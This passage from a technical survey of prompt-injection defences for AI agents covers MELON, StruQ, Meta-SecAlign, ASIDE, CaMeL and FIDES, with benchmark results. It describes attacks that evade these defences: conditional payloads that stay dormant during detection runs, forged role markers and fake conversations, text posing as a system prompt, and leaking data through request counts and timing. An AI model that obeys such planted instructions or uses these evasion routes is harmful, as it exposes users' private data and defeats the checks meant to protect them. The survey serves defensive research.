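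The attacker therefore received feedback calculated from the real key, which is secret under DataSentinel's threat model, so the result is less direct evidence about an attacker without the key. However, under that threat model the attacker has the detection model itself, and could probably get similar feedback by practising with substitute keys.

### MELON's hidden request

Known-answer detection tests an email before the assistant acts on it. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed checking the assistant's actions instead. The researchers reasoned that a successful payload makes the assistant take an action it would probably still take if the user had asked for something else.

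MELON runs the model twice at each step. In the original run, the model reads the user's request and the tool results so far, and proposes its next tool calls. In the masked run, it reads the tool results with a dummy request in place of the user's. The dummy request tells the model to follow any instructions it finds in a file and then summarize the file's contents. Like known-answer detection, MELON depends on the model obeying the payload during the test.

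Ordinary software then compares the tool calls from the two runs before the application executes any of them. It turns each call into a short description, converts the descriptions into embeddings, and raises an alarm if the similarity between any two exceeds 0.8. For outgoing emails it compares only the recipients, because the model may word the message differently each time. If a planted instruction makes the assistant write to the attacker in both runs, the matching address reveals the attack. If the inbox is harmless, the masked run should produce a summary and no tool calls.

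The two runs may not follow the payload at the same time. The original run might finish the user's task first, while the masked run doesn't have that task and may follow the payload immediately. MELON therefore records every tool call from the masked run and checks the original run's later calls against all of them. It doesn't raise an alarm merely because the masked run made a call, since that would stop the user's work even when the payload didn't influence the original run.

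On GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate for four static attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. The strongest of the four succeeded 51.03% of the time without a defence and 0.95% with MELON. But MELON roughly doubles the cost of calling the model, and the share of tasks the assistant completed when there was no attack fell from 80.41% to 68.04%.

MELON also raised false alarms on 9.28% of harmless tasks. In one, the user asked the assistant to pay a bill, and the bill contained instructions for a bank transfer. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to a real risk, because the assistant was acting on unverified instructions. An attacker could indeed alter the account number, but an assistant that can't pay a genuine bill isn't doing what the user asked.

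MELON compares only tool calls. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 static attacks that got past it and found that 73% did their harm through the assistant's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

### What knowing about MELON was worth

MELON's threat model assumes the attacker can't see what goes into the model or comes out of it. Under this assumption, the dummy request is hidden from the attacker, although the paper prints it in full. To get past MELON, the attacker needs the model to make the harmful call in the original run but not in the masked one.

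On Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON and in 95% with full information about it. Without that information, the search happened to find payloads that worked with the real request and failed with the dummy one. With it, the search quickly produced a payload that told the assistant to disregard the attacker's instruction if it was summarising a file.

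With no defence, the ASR on the same model was 100%, so MELON stopped the search in 24% of scenarios when the attacker was uninformed and in only 5% when the attacker was fully informed. Knowing both MELON's general design and the exact dummy request therefore raised the ASR by 19 percentage points in that test. Nasr and colleagues didn't report results for an attacker who knew the design but not the request, so it's unclear how much keeping the request secret helps.

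Participants in Nasr and colleagues' human contest attacked MELON in one scenario on six model settings. The success rate was lower with MELON in five of the six. With Gemini 2.5 Pro using extended reasoning, for example, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. As with spotlighting, the two groups of submissions may reflect different levels of skill and effort. These figures are shares of individual submissions, so they can't be compared with the search's success rates, which count a scenario as broken if any one of up to 800 attempts works.

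The attacker might need to narrow the winning condition for the mail assistant, for example so that it applies to files but not to an inbox. The mail assistant's user also wants a summary, so a payload that switched itself off for every summary would fail in the original run too.

### Changing the secret and isolating it

Using a new key for every test stops an attacker from reusing an old one, but the key is still in the context window. DataFlip's 94.8% extraction rate came from an experiment with hundreds of different keys. Hiding the wording of the detection instruction may not help much either. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a payload could still distinguish a test with a fixed answer from a real task whose answer depends on the data, though they did not test this.

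Another option is to train the detector on conditional payloads. Choudhary and colleagues expect this to stop particular examples but not their practically unlimited rewordings. The training would also be inconsistent, since the detection model should obey planted instructions except when they ask for the key.

They also consider testing every slice of an email separately, in the hope of finding the attacker's instruction without the condition around it. This separates parts of the payload from one another but still exposes the key to each part. It is also slow. A 1,000-word email has 500,500 unbroken runs of words, and at the 1.6 seconds per test that DataSentinel's researchers measured, testing them one at a time would take about nine days. Testing only runs of whole sentences would be faster, but a 50-sentence email would still take 34 minutes.

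Zhu and colleagues propose a variation on MELON with several dummy requests, such as checking grammar or translating the text. They tried alternatives one at a time, and the ASR for a static attack on GPT-4o stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%. With n requests, MELON would average the similarity between the original run and each masked run, and raise an alarm if the average exceeded a threshold θ. If μ is the expected similarity for an attack, they show that the probability of missing it is at most

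exp( −2n(μ − θ)² )

With 100 requests, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, this is about 0.034%. (The paper gives 0.018%, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

The bound applies only when μ is greater than θ. An attacker can try to break that condition with a payload that acts only on the request they expect from the user, such as a question about unread email. This doesn't require knowing any of the dummy requests. The masked runs would produce no matching calls, μ would fall below θ, and adding more requests would make the detector more likely to miss the attack. If μ were 0.3, the chance of catching the attack would be at most 0.034% by the same inequality.

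These changes vary the secret or the text under test, but none isolates the secret from the payload. Known-answer detection can't do this because the model has to read both. MELON compares tool calls in ordinary software, where the payload can't alter the comparison, but its dummy request still shares a context window with the attacker's text. Choudhary and colleagues recommend detectors that don't have to follow planted instructions. The detection model would then only judge whether a text contains an attack, and there would be no key to protect.

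## Separate channels for instructions and data inside the model

Random markers and hidden keys are in the same context window as the payload, so an attacker can refer to them without knowing them. Some researchers have instead tried to give the model separate channels for instructions and data. This should protect the model even when the attacker knows exactly how the channels work, because the protection depends on what the attacker can write. Most chat models already have a basic version in their chat template.

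### How a chat template works

An application stores the text for a chat model as a list of messages, each with a role and content. In the email example, the list contains a system message with the developer's instructions, a user message asking for a summary, and a tool message with the fetched emails. The model accepts only a single sequence of tokens, so the chat template joins the messages into one string and puts a marker at the start of each to show its role. A tokenizer then converts the string into numbers, one for each token.

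The model's developer reserves certain token numbers for the role markers alone. In training, the markers appear only at the boundaries between messages, and the model learns to treat the text after each one according to the role that marker indicates.

An attacker can type the characters of a role marker into an email. A well-written library converts them into tokens for ordinary letters and punctuation, but a poorly written one converts them into the reserved token, so the model receives the same token as if the developer had started a new message.

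### Knowing the signal and sending it

The telephone history that Hines and colleagues used as an analogy for spotlighting also helps to explain what a separate channel adds. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes how phones signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the same tone, and people used it to make free calls.

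The trick worked only if the caller knew the tone and the voice line carried it to the switch. With a separate control line, a caller who knows every signal still cannot send one, because the handset connects only to the voice line. Hines and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in language models, because a model treats all tokens in roughly the same way, whereas the old telephone system's control tones differed from speech.

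A defence that marks channels can assume that the attacker can't see the markers, or that the attacker can't write them. The first assumption is usually false for role markers, because developers of open models publish their chat templates. It is also less useful, because an attacker who can write markers only has to find or guess the right one. If the attacker can't get a marker into the token sequence, knowing it doesn't let them forge a boundary.

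### StruQ

StruQ assumes the attacker knows the developer's prompt and the exact format but can change only the data. The application passes the prompt and the data to StruQ separately, much as modern databases accept a command and a user's text as separate arguments.

A program called the front end then combines the instructions and data, using reserved tokens as delimiters. Before combining them, it deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one copy can create another. For example, deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab".

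The other half of StruQ is training. Chen and colleagues started with a standard set of instructions, data and correct responses. They left half the examples unchanged and, in the rest, added a second instruction to the data if there was any. In half of these altered examples, they put a false response and imitation delimiters before the second instruction, as if the model had finished its first task and received another. The correct response always answered the original instruction.

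The StruQ paper reports tests of the method on Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, using payloads that told the model to print a particular word. The table gives the Llama results for payloads containing a false response and various delimiters. The original delimiters consisted of three hash marks, a word such as "instruction" and a colon.

| Delimiters in the payload | ASR, no defence | ASR, StruQ |
|---|---|---|
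| Exact copies | 96% | 0% |
| One hash mark instead of three | 91% | 1% |
| Capitalised word | 89% | 0% |
| Misspelt word | 85% | 0% |
| Word with a similar meaning | 61% | 0% |

Training stops payloads that use near copies of the delimiters, but the filter is still needed to stop exact copies. Chen and colleagues say that payloads with the real delimiters would work without it. The model has learned to follow any instructions that come after those tokens, so if an attacker could write them, it would treat the attacker's instructions as the developer's.

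Another test suggests that secrecy contributes little. The researchers replaced some or all of the reserved tokens with ordinary text that anyone could type, but kept the training and the filter. In every version, the highest attack success rate for payloads with exact or slightly altered delimiters was 1%.

StruQ hardly affected the quality of the models' ordinary answers. It suits applications where a developer can separate instructions from data, but Chen and colleagues did not design it for open-ended chatbots, whose users would have to label each part of what they type.

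### SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

StruQ trains a model to give the right response but never shows it which response to avoid. If x is an input with a payload and y_w is the right response, StruQ minimises −log p(y_w | x), which is small when the model is likely to produce y_w. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, so y_w can become more likely without the attacker's preferred response becoming much less likely, unlike in a classifier with two possible answers, where making one more likely makes the other less likely.

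Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore trained models on pairs of responses. Suppose the user asks for a recipe, the data is the word "omelette", and the payload asks about the origins of yoga. The desired response y_w is an omelette recipe, and the undesired response y_l is a history of yoga. Training minimises

−log σ( β log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

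where π is the probability the model gives to a response and π_ref is the probability before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training responds to changes in these probabilities. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. It falls as the recipe becomes more likely relative to the history of yoga, compared with the original model. This method is called direct preference optimisation.

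SecAlign also assumes an attacker who knows the prompt and its format but can't modify them. In testing, the researchers also gave the attacker the model's parameters. Handwritten payloads never succeeded. The strongest attack used the parameters to optimise the payload and succeeded 8% of the time on Llama 3 8B.

Later tests in *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to larger models and more realistic tasks, with less favourable results. On AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of users' tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% afterwards. The training examples had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, and the model had learned to ignore the last instruction in its input. When the system message also contained instructions, the last instruction was the user's own request, and the model often returned nothing.

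The attack success rate against SecAlign on AgentDojo was 0%, but an assistant that does almost nothing would also have a low rate. The model could also achieve a low rate by learning where payloads usually appeared, without learning which channel they came from.

Meta-SecAlign put half of the simple payloads at the start of the data and used the original model to write the desired and undesired responses, so that training would not push it towards another model's style. The resulting model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks, with an attack success rate of 1.9%. It did better than the original model partly because it less often failed to make a tool call or got stuck repeating one, though the researchers couldn't explain why.

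Meta-SecAlign has a separate message role for untrusted data. Under its threat model, the attacker knows the chat template, but the library prevents text in one message from escaping into another. An attacker can still write text that looks like a role marker, and the researchers included such payloads in their tests.

### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, also published in 2024, extends the idea to more than two channels. System messages have the highest priority, user messages come next, and tool outputs have the lowest. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher priority. Chen and colleagues note in *StruQ* that OpenAI used the scheme in GPT-4o mini.

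Like StruQ, the hierarchy needs software that prevents an email from introducing a real role marker, even if the attacker knows the markers. The model must also apply the priorities correctly. Chen and colleagues tested commercial models by putting payloads in tool output, the channel that these models should trust least, and found that they applied the priorities unevenly.

| Model | AgentDojo ASR | InjecAgent ASR | SEP ASR |
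|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 22.7% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.3% | 0.2% | 74.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 1.9% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent will take a harmful action, such as sending out private data. SEP puts an unrelated, generally harmless instruction in the data. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro rejected nearly all the harmful requests but followed most of the harmless ones. This suggests the models were recognising suspicious requests more than ignoring instructions from the tool channel. An attacker could exploit this by making a harmful request look routine. These products may also have had other defences, so the results don't measure the hierarchy alone.

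### Imitating a chat template

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested attacks in which the attacker does write role markers. The attacker controls only a tool's output and can't see the user's request or the agent's prompts. The payload contains a forged system message to get the model's attention, followed by a forged user message with the attacker's instruction.

The table compares this with an ordinary payload on AgentDojo. The first six models have public templates, but the last three don't, so for those the researchers used a template from an open model by the same company.

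| Target | Ordinary payload | Forged messages | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 17.5% | 54.8% | Its own |
| GPT-oss | 0.3% | 51.4% | Its own |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | Its own |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | Its own |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | Its own |
| Llama-4 | 1.0% | 17.2% | Its own |
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 40.1% | GPT-oss |
| Grok-3 | 8.2% | 37.0% | Grok-2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.2% | 10.3% | Gemma-3 |

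Chang and colleagues found that a template borrowed from another model generally worked better the more it resembled the target's own. Keeping a template private did little to protect GPT-4o or Grok-3, because attacks using a related template still worked. It may have helped protect Gemini, against which five of the seven templates the researchers tried worked less well than an ordinary payload.

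An attacker who doesn't know which model the agent uses can include several templates at once. Chang and colleagues built each forged marker by joining the equivalent markers from all the models in their study. On the three models they tested, the combined markers worked better than the ordinary payload and gave more consistent results than picking one template at random.

Forged markers also let an attacker fake a whole conversation in a single email. The researchers put a false seven-turn conversation in one tool output, with a user and an assistant gradually agreeing that the attacker's task is necessary. This raised the ASR on AgentDojo to 80.5% on Qwen-3, but it succeeded only 13.9% of the time on Kimi-K2, less than half as often as the simpler forgery.

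Forged markers could work because the software turns them into real role tokens, or because the model responds to any text that resembles those tokens. To see whether a filter would stop the attack, Chang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the characters in the templates. Many of the altered markers could no longer be turned into real role tokens, but the payloads still did better than ordinary ones on all three models tested. Resemblance alone therefore seems to account for at least part of the effect.

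Attacks that used near copies of StruQ's delimiters failed almost every time, probably because StruQ's training included imitation delimiters. A filter that removes exact copies of role markers is therefore useful, but the model also needs to learn that an imitation has no authority. Defences added to the prompt did not make up for a lack of this training. Chang and colleagues tried putting delimiters around the tool output, warning the model about injections, and repeating the user's request, but forged messages still succeeded more often against these defences than ordinary payloads did with no defence.

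### Text that sounds like a system message

Nasr and colleagues showed that an attacker can defeat StruQ without forging any of its reserved tokens. Their reinforcement-learning attack, which could add text only to the start of the data, made the model print a chosen word in every case they tested.

Most of the successful payloads impersonated a system prompt. The one Nasr and colleagues print starts with the label "System" and ordinary guidance for an assistant, then presents the attacker's word as something the software needs at the start of every answer. It contains no string that StruQ's filter would delete. The payload stays in the data channel, where the model should ignore instructions, but the model follows them because they read like a developer's.

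Nasr and colleagues also attacked Meta-SecAlign with their automated search. The search achieved an ASR of 96%, compared with the 2% that Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported on AgentDojo's static attacks. The table compares these results with earlier tests of the same defences. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's parameters to find a string of tokens, usually unreadable, that makes the payload more effective.

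| Defence | Attack | What guided the attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama 7B | TAP | The model's responses | 9% |
| StruQ, Llama 7B | GCG | The model's parameters | 58% |
| StruQ | Reinforcement learning | A score for each attempt | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | Static | Nothing | 2% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | GCG | The model's parameters | 47.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | Automated search | Responses and scores | 96% |

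The most successful attack on each defence did not need the model's parameters, so keeping them secret would not have protected either model from an attacker who could practise on it and score the results. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the GCG tests used text tasks, while the search used agent tasks with many attempts per scenario. But TAP's 9% was clearly a poor predictor of how StruQ would perform against a more determined attacker who also lacked the parameters.

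The spotlighting tests showed that simple attacks are much less likely to work on Meta-SecAlign than on ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, but almost all of that benefit disappeared once the attacker could adapt.

Nasr and colleagues compare these defences to early work on image classifiers. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered images did not protect it against new alterations. Researchers made more progress when they trained the classifier to resist the strongest attacks they could generate during training. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign were trained on simple payloads prepared in advance, rather than against an attacker who kept improving.

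In the 2026 revision of their paper, Chen and colleagues accept that Meta-SecAlign remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. They also point to a newer attack that hid instructions in images and succeeded against a Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen3.6-27B. That attack was black-box, so it did not require the model's parameters either.

### Marking the source of every token

In a chat template, a token's role depends on the markers around it, and the word "send" enters the model in the same form whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) proposed marking the role in the embedding that the model first looks up for each token. ASIDE uses the normal embedding for tokens in instructions and a rotated version for tokens in data.

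The rotation takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time and changes each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). For example, (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). The new embedding has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it. Relationships between data tokens also stay the same, so after some further training the model can still use what it has learned about their meanings.

ASIDE does not rely on secrecy, since the rotation is fixed and public. The application decides which tokens to rotate based on where they came from. An attacker can type a role marker, a delimiter or a description of the rotation, but the application will rotate all of it. This comes closer to a separate channel than a chat template does, because no text in the email can change whether it is rotated.

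Zverev and colleagues trained six models on ordinary instructions and data, with no examples of attacks. They compared ASIDE with standard models that had special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. The table gives averages for the six models.

| Benchmark | ASR, standard model | ASR, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
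| StruQ, familiar types of attack | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar types of attack | 45% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results. On the familiar StruQ attacks, ASIDE reduced the ASR from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier method, ISE, which adds a learned set of numbers to each embedding according to its source, made almost no difference on average.

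To find out why, the researchers tested whether a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens at each stage of processing in Llama 3.1 8B. With ISE, the classifier was perfectly accurate at the start, but its accuracy later fell to about the level of the standard model. A mark whose effect fades before the model decides what to do is of little use, even if the attacker can't alter it. The distinction lasted longer with ASIDE.

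In another test, the researchers gave the planted instructions the embeddings of genuine instructions and left everything else the same. The model followed them almost twice as often, which shows that the rotation was protecting the model and gives some idea of what an attacker would gain by being able to write the channel marks. But the model still followed correctly marked payloads more than half as often as wrongly marked ones, so making the marks impossible to forge removed less than half of the problem in this test.

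These benchmarks used static payloads, so the attacks didn't need the models' parameters. The results don't show how ASIDE would perform against an automated search or an attack that used the parameters to counteract the rotation. A payload that sounds like a system prompt would still reach the model, though in rotated form. Zverev and colleagues also tested only single requests, on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. An email assistant that makes several tool calls would have to track the source of each piece of text, including anything the model writes after reading an untrusted email.

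## Separation enforced by software around the model

ASIDE and similar methods mark untrusted text inside the model, but the model still decides whether to act on it. A developer can instead keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions and use ordinary software to track where each piece of data came from. Even an attacker who knows the whole design then has no direct way to give that model an instruction, but they may be able to corrupt the data it works with or infer private information from the assistant's visible behavior.

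### Two models with different powers

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output. It refers to each result by a name, such as `$summary1`, and ordinary software fills in the text when showing it to the user. If an email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the quarantined model can't carry it out.

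Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and a payload in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

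The dual-model pattern protects the assistant's control flow (which actions it takes and in what order) but not its data flow (the values that pass from one action to the next). Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") to protect both.

### One email task in CaMeL

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model reads only this request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

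```
mail = latest_email()
addr = ask_quarantined("Bob's address", mail, type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=addr, body="Reminder: we meet tomorrow.")
```

The attacker's email can't affect the plan, because nothing has opened the email yet. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, now runs the program one line at a time.

The interpreter fetches the email and attaches labels to it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one label that records the sources of a value and another that records who may read it. The quarantined model then reads the email and returns an address. Because the interpreter produced `addr` from `mail`, it gives `addr` the same untrusted source.

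Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool call and the labels on its arguments. In this example, the policy allows the assistant to send email only to a trusted recipient. If a payload has made the quarantined model return the attacker's address, the label shows that the address came from an untrusted email, and CaMeL stops the call or asks the user to approve it.

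The policy doesn't establish whether the address belongs to Bob. A genuine address taken from the email has the same source label as a forged one, so the user may have to approve both unless the address is already on a list of known contacts. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that people who receive many approval requests may start approving them without reading them.

### What an attacker gains from knowing the design

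Known-answer detection fails when a payload refers to the hidden key. In CaMeL, the payload reaches only the quarantined model. Even if the payload accurately describes the plan, the labels and the policy, that model can only return a value. The interpreter labels the value by its source, regardless of how the payload describes itself.

CaMeL's protection of the plan therefore doesn't depend on secrecy, and researchers who study these designs assume that attackers know a lot. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) treats the models, system messages and tool descriptions as public. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the attacker knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan.

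Publication still helps an attacker look for harmful actions that the policy allows. If the policy lets the assistant write to anyone in the company, an attacker with access to a company mailbox has an approved destination for stolen data. The protection also depends on correct labels and on an interpreter without exploitable bugs.

### Labels and rules in FIDES

CaMeL's labels are an example of information-flow control, an older idea in computer security in which software labels data and restricts where it can go. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft applied it in a system called FIDES. CaMeL's privileged model writes a whole plan in advance, while FIDES's planning model chooses one action at a time and can take trusted results into account. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

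Each value has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. A value derived from several documents may go only to people who are allowed to read all of them. If Ana and Bob can read one email, and Bob and Carol can read another, the label for a summary of both is

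{Ana, Bob} ∩ {Bob, Carol} = {Bob}

FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. A policy can require that only trusted data influenced the choice of a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, and that information goes only to people who are allowed to read it. The developer can set different requirements for different arguments. For an outgoing message, the choice of tool and the recipient might have to be trusted, while the body could include text from the web.

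The planning model can't plan some requests without learning something from untrusted text. For example, the user may ask the assistant to add a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. FIDES can send a yes-or-no question to a quarantined model and reveal only the answer to the planning model. A single yes or no can't carry an instruction, so a policy may reasonably allow it, although the attacker may still be able to force a yes.

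### Measured security and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a static attack. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, excluding cases the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged, and the share of users' tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
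| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks whether or not the agent used FIDES's variables, but the variables let the agent complete more tasks under those checks. Averaged over the four settings, an ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with checks. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

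The zeros depend on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the labels covered every place where a payload could appear. A company would have to decide which fields to trust without knowing where payloads could appear. The cases the researchers removed also included attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions, though a user who received a false summary might well count that as a successful attack.

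*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while keeping task performance comparable. A later test suggests a larger loss of performance. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the benchmark's 97 user tasks, with no attacks. It completed 49 tasks and blocked 26 for breaking a policy. In the other 22, the plan didn't do what the user had asked. A stronger model might write better plans for those 22, but it wouldn't necessarily help with the 26 that were blocked.

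Foerster and colleagues adapted both systems to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write instructions in advance for situations such as a login page or a cookie notice. The resulting CaMeL plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls on AgentDojo.

The researchers say their design retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure comes from 109 tasks that a Claude agent could do without the defence, and it counts a task as completed if any of five attempts worked. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because its planning model reread the whole history at every step.

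### Confidentiality defined by what the attacker observes

These tests measure whether an attacker can make the assistant do something wrong. An attacker may also learn private information from an assistant that does everything correctly. Ruling this out requires that nothing the attacker can observe depends on the private data.

Let q be the user's request, a the text the attacker planted, and d the private data. Let O(q, a, d) be everything the attacker observes, including messages, web requests, errors and delays. The system keeps d confidential if, for every q and a and for any two values d₁ and d₂,

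O(q, a, d₁) = O(q, a, d₂)

Computer scientists call this property non-interference. Because a language model's output can vary at random, the two sides should be read as probabilities, so that each possible observation is as likely under d₁ as under d₂. The rule also needs an exception for data that the user deliberately sends to the attacker.

FIDES guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which requires a given sequence of tool calls to produce the same attacker-visible results whatever the private data. It doesn't cover what the attacker learns from seeing which sequence the assistant chose. Costa and colleagues state this limit, and also exclude timing and the size of network messages. They argue that full non-interference would be too restrictive, since it would essentially forbid any action that outsiders can see once the assistant has read private data. For example, a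 mail assistant that had opened the inbox could no longer visit a public website.

### Counting web requests

Suppose the user asks the assistant to convert every unpaid invoice in their inbox into pounds. The assistant's plan fetches the same public exchange-rate page once for each invoice, and the attacker runs the website that hosts the page. The inbox contains between zero and seven unpaid invoices.

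Every request is identical and, unlike the image address in EchoLeak, contains nothing from the inbox, so a policy that inspects the arguments of these calls would find nothing wrong. The attacker can still count the requests in the server's log. Three invoices produce three requests and five produce five, so

O(q, a, 3) ≠ O(q, a, 5)

and the system doesn't keep the number of invoices confidential.

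The amount of information is limited. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If pₙ is the probability of n invoices, the count reveals

−Σ pₙ log₂ pₙ ≤ log₂ 8 = 3 bits

It reveals all three bits only if the eight counts are equally likely. If the user has no unpaid invoices half the time, and the other seven counts are equally likely, it reveals about 2.4 bits. If the assistant's software caches the page after the first fetch and reuses the copy, the attacker learns only whether there were any unpaid invoices.

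A payload could make the same route more dangerous. Suppose the quarantined model reads the whole inbox to produce the list of invoices. A planted email might cause it to return a list whose length depends on something else in the inbox, such as part of a security code. The assistant would still follow the user's plan, but the number of requests would reveal information that the attacker had chosen. The leak would be slow, at three bits per count. A six-digit code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits, so the attacker would need at least seven counts, each conveying a different part of the code.

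The developer could close this route by making the assistant fetch the page seven times whatever the inbox contains. If the eight counts are equally likely, this doubles the average number of fetches, from 3.5 to seven. Fetching the page once for every such request would also hide the count and would take fewer fetches.

### Errors and delays

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) discusses loop counts, errors and timing as ways that information could leak from CaMeL. It proposes countermeasures but doesn't report tests of these leaks.

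An error can reveal one bit if it occurs only when the private data meets some condition. For example, a plan might search the inbox for a message from a certain bank and then visit the attacker's website. If the search fails when there is no such message, and the visit never comes, the attacker has some evidence that the inbox doesn't contain one. Tallam and Miller suggest returning errors as ordinary values, so that the plan continues in the same way whether or not the step succeeded.

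A delay can reveal more than one bit, up to log₂ b bits if the attacker can distinguish b different lengths of delay. A system can hide the differences by always waiting as long as the slowest case would take, but this slows its answers. For loops, Tallam and Miller recommend limiting the number of repetitions, combining requests, or applying stricter checks when private data determines how many times a loop runs.

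A policy refusal can also leak information, since the attacker may notice that an expected email never arrived. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks some policies before the assistant runs any tools. A refusal at this stage depends on the user's request and not on the inbox, so it can't reveal what the inbox contains. CaMeL still has to check other policies while the plan runs, such as those that depend on who can currently read a file.

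### Inferring the user's question from page visits

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an attacker could learn from an agent's choice of web pages. The attacker knows nothing about the user's question. On a page the agent is likely to visit, the attacker adds a link to a site they control, where the agent finds several descriptions of further reading, each with its own web address. The agent's choice suggests what it is looking for, and the attacker can then offer narrower choices.

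In one example, the user asks why influenza can be more severe than COVID-19 in children. The agent chooses biological mechanisms over clinical outcomes, then immune response over pathogenesis. It sends no private text to the site, but the attacker learns from these choices roughly which part of the question the agent is working on.

A choice among k pages can reveal at most log₂ k bits, the same limit as for a count with k possible values. Liang and colleagues compared several signals in a test with four possible answers, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. When the agent produced a visible signal, the attacker identified the right answer 93.8% of the time from the agent's choice of page, 73.5% from the number of requests and 58.6% from timing. Caching and repeated requests made counts less reliable, and ordinary network delays interfered with timing.

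The researchers then ran the full attack on four agents, each with three language models, using 500 questions from Stack Exchange. They scored the recovered topics using F1, which combines the share of real topics found with the share of guesses that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.89 with no defence and 0.87 with FIDES. These averages cover only the cases where the attacker obtained a usable series of choices, which happened 94% of the time without a defence.

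The information came from the agents' choices. When the researchers replaced one agent's choices with random ones, the F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.10. The results for FIDES don't contradict its guarantee, because explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an attacker learns from the agent's choice of actions.

The attack also shows that the definition of confidentiality depends on what counts as private. The formula compares different private data for the same request q, so a system could satisfy it and still reveal the request. Protecting the request as well would require the observations to be the same for different values of q.

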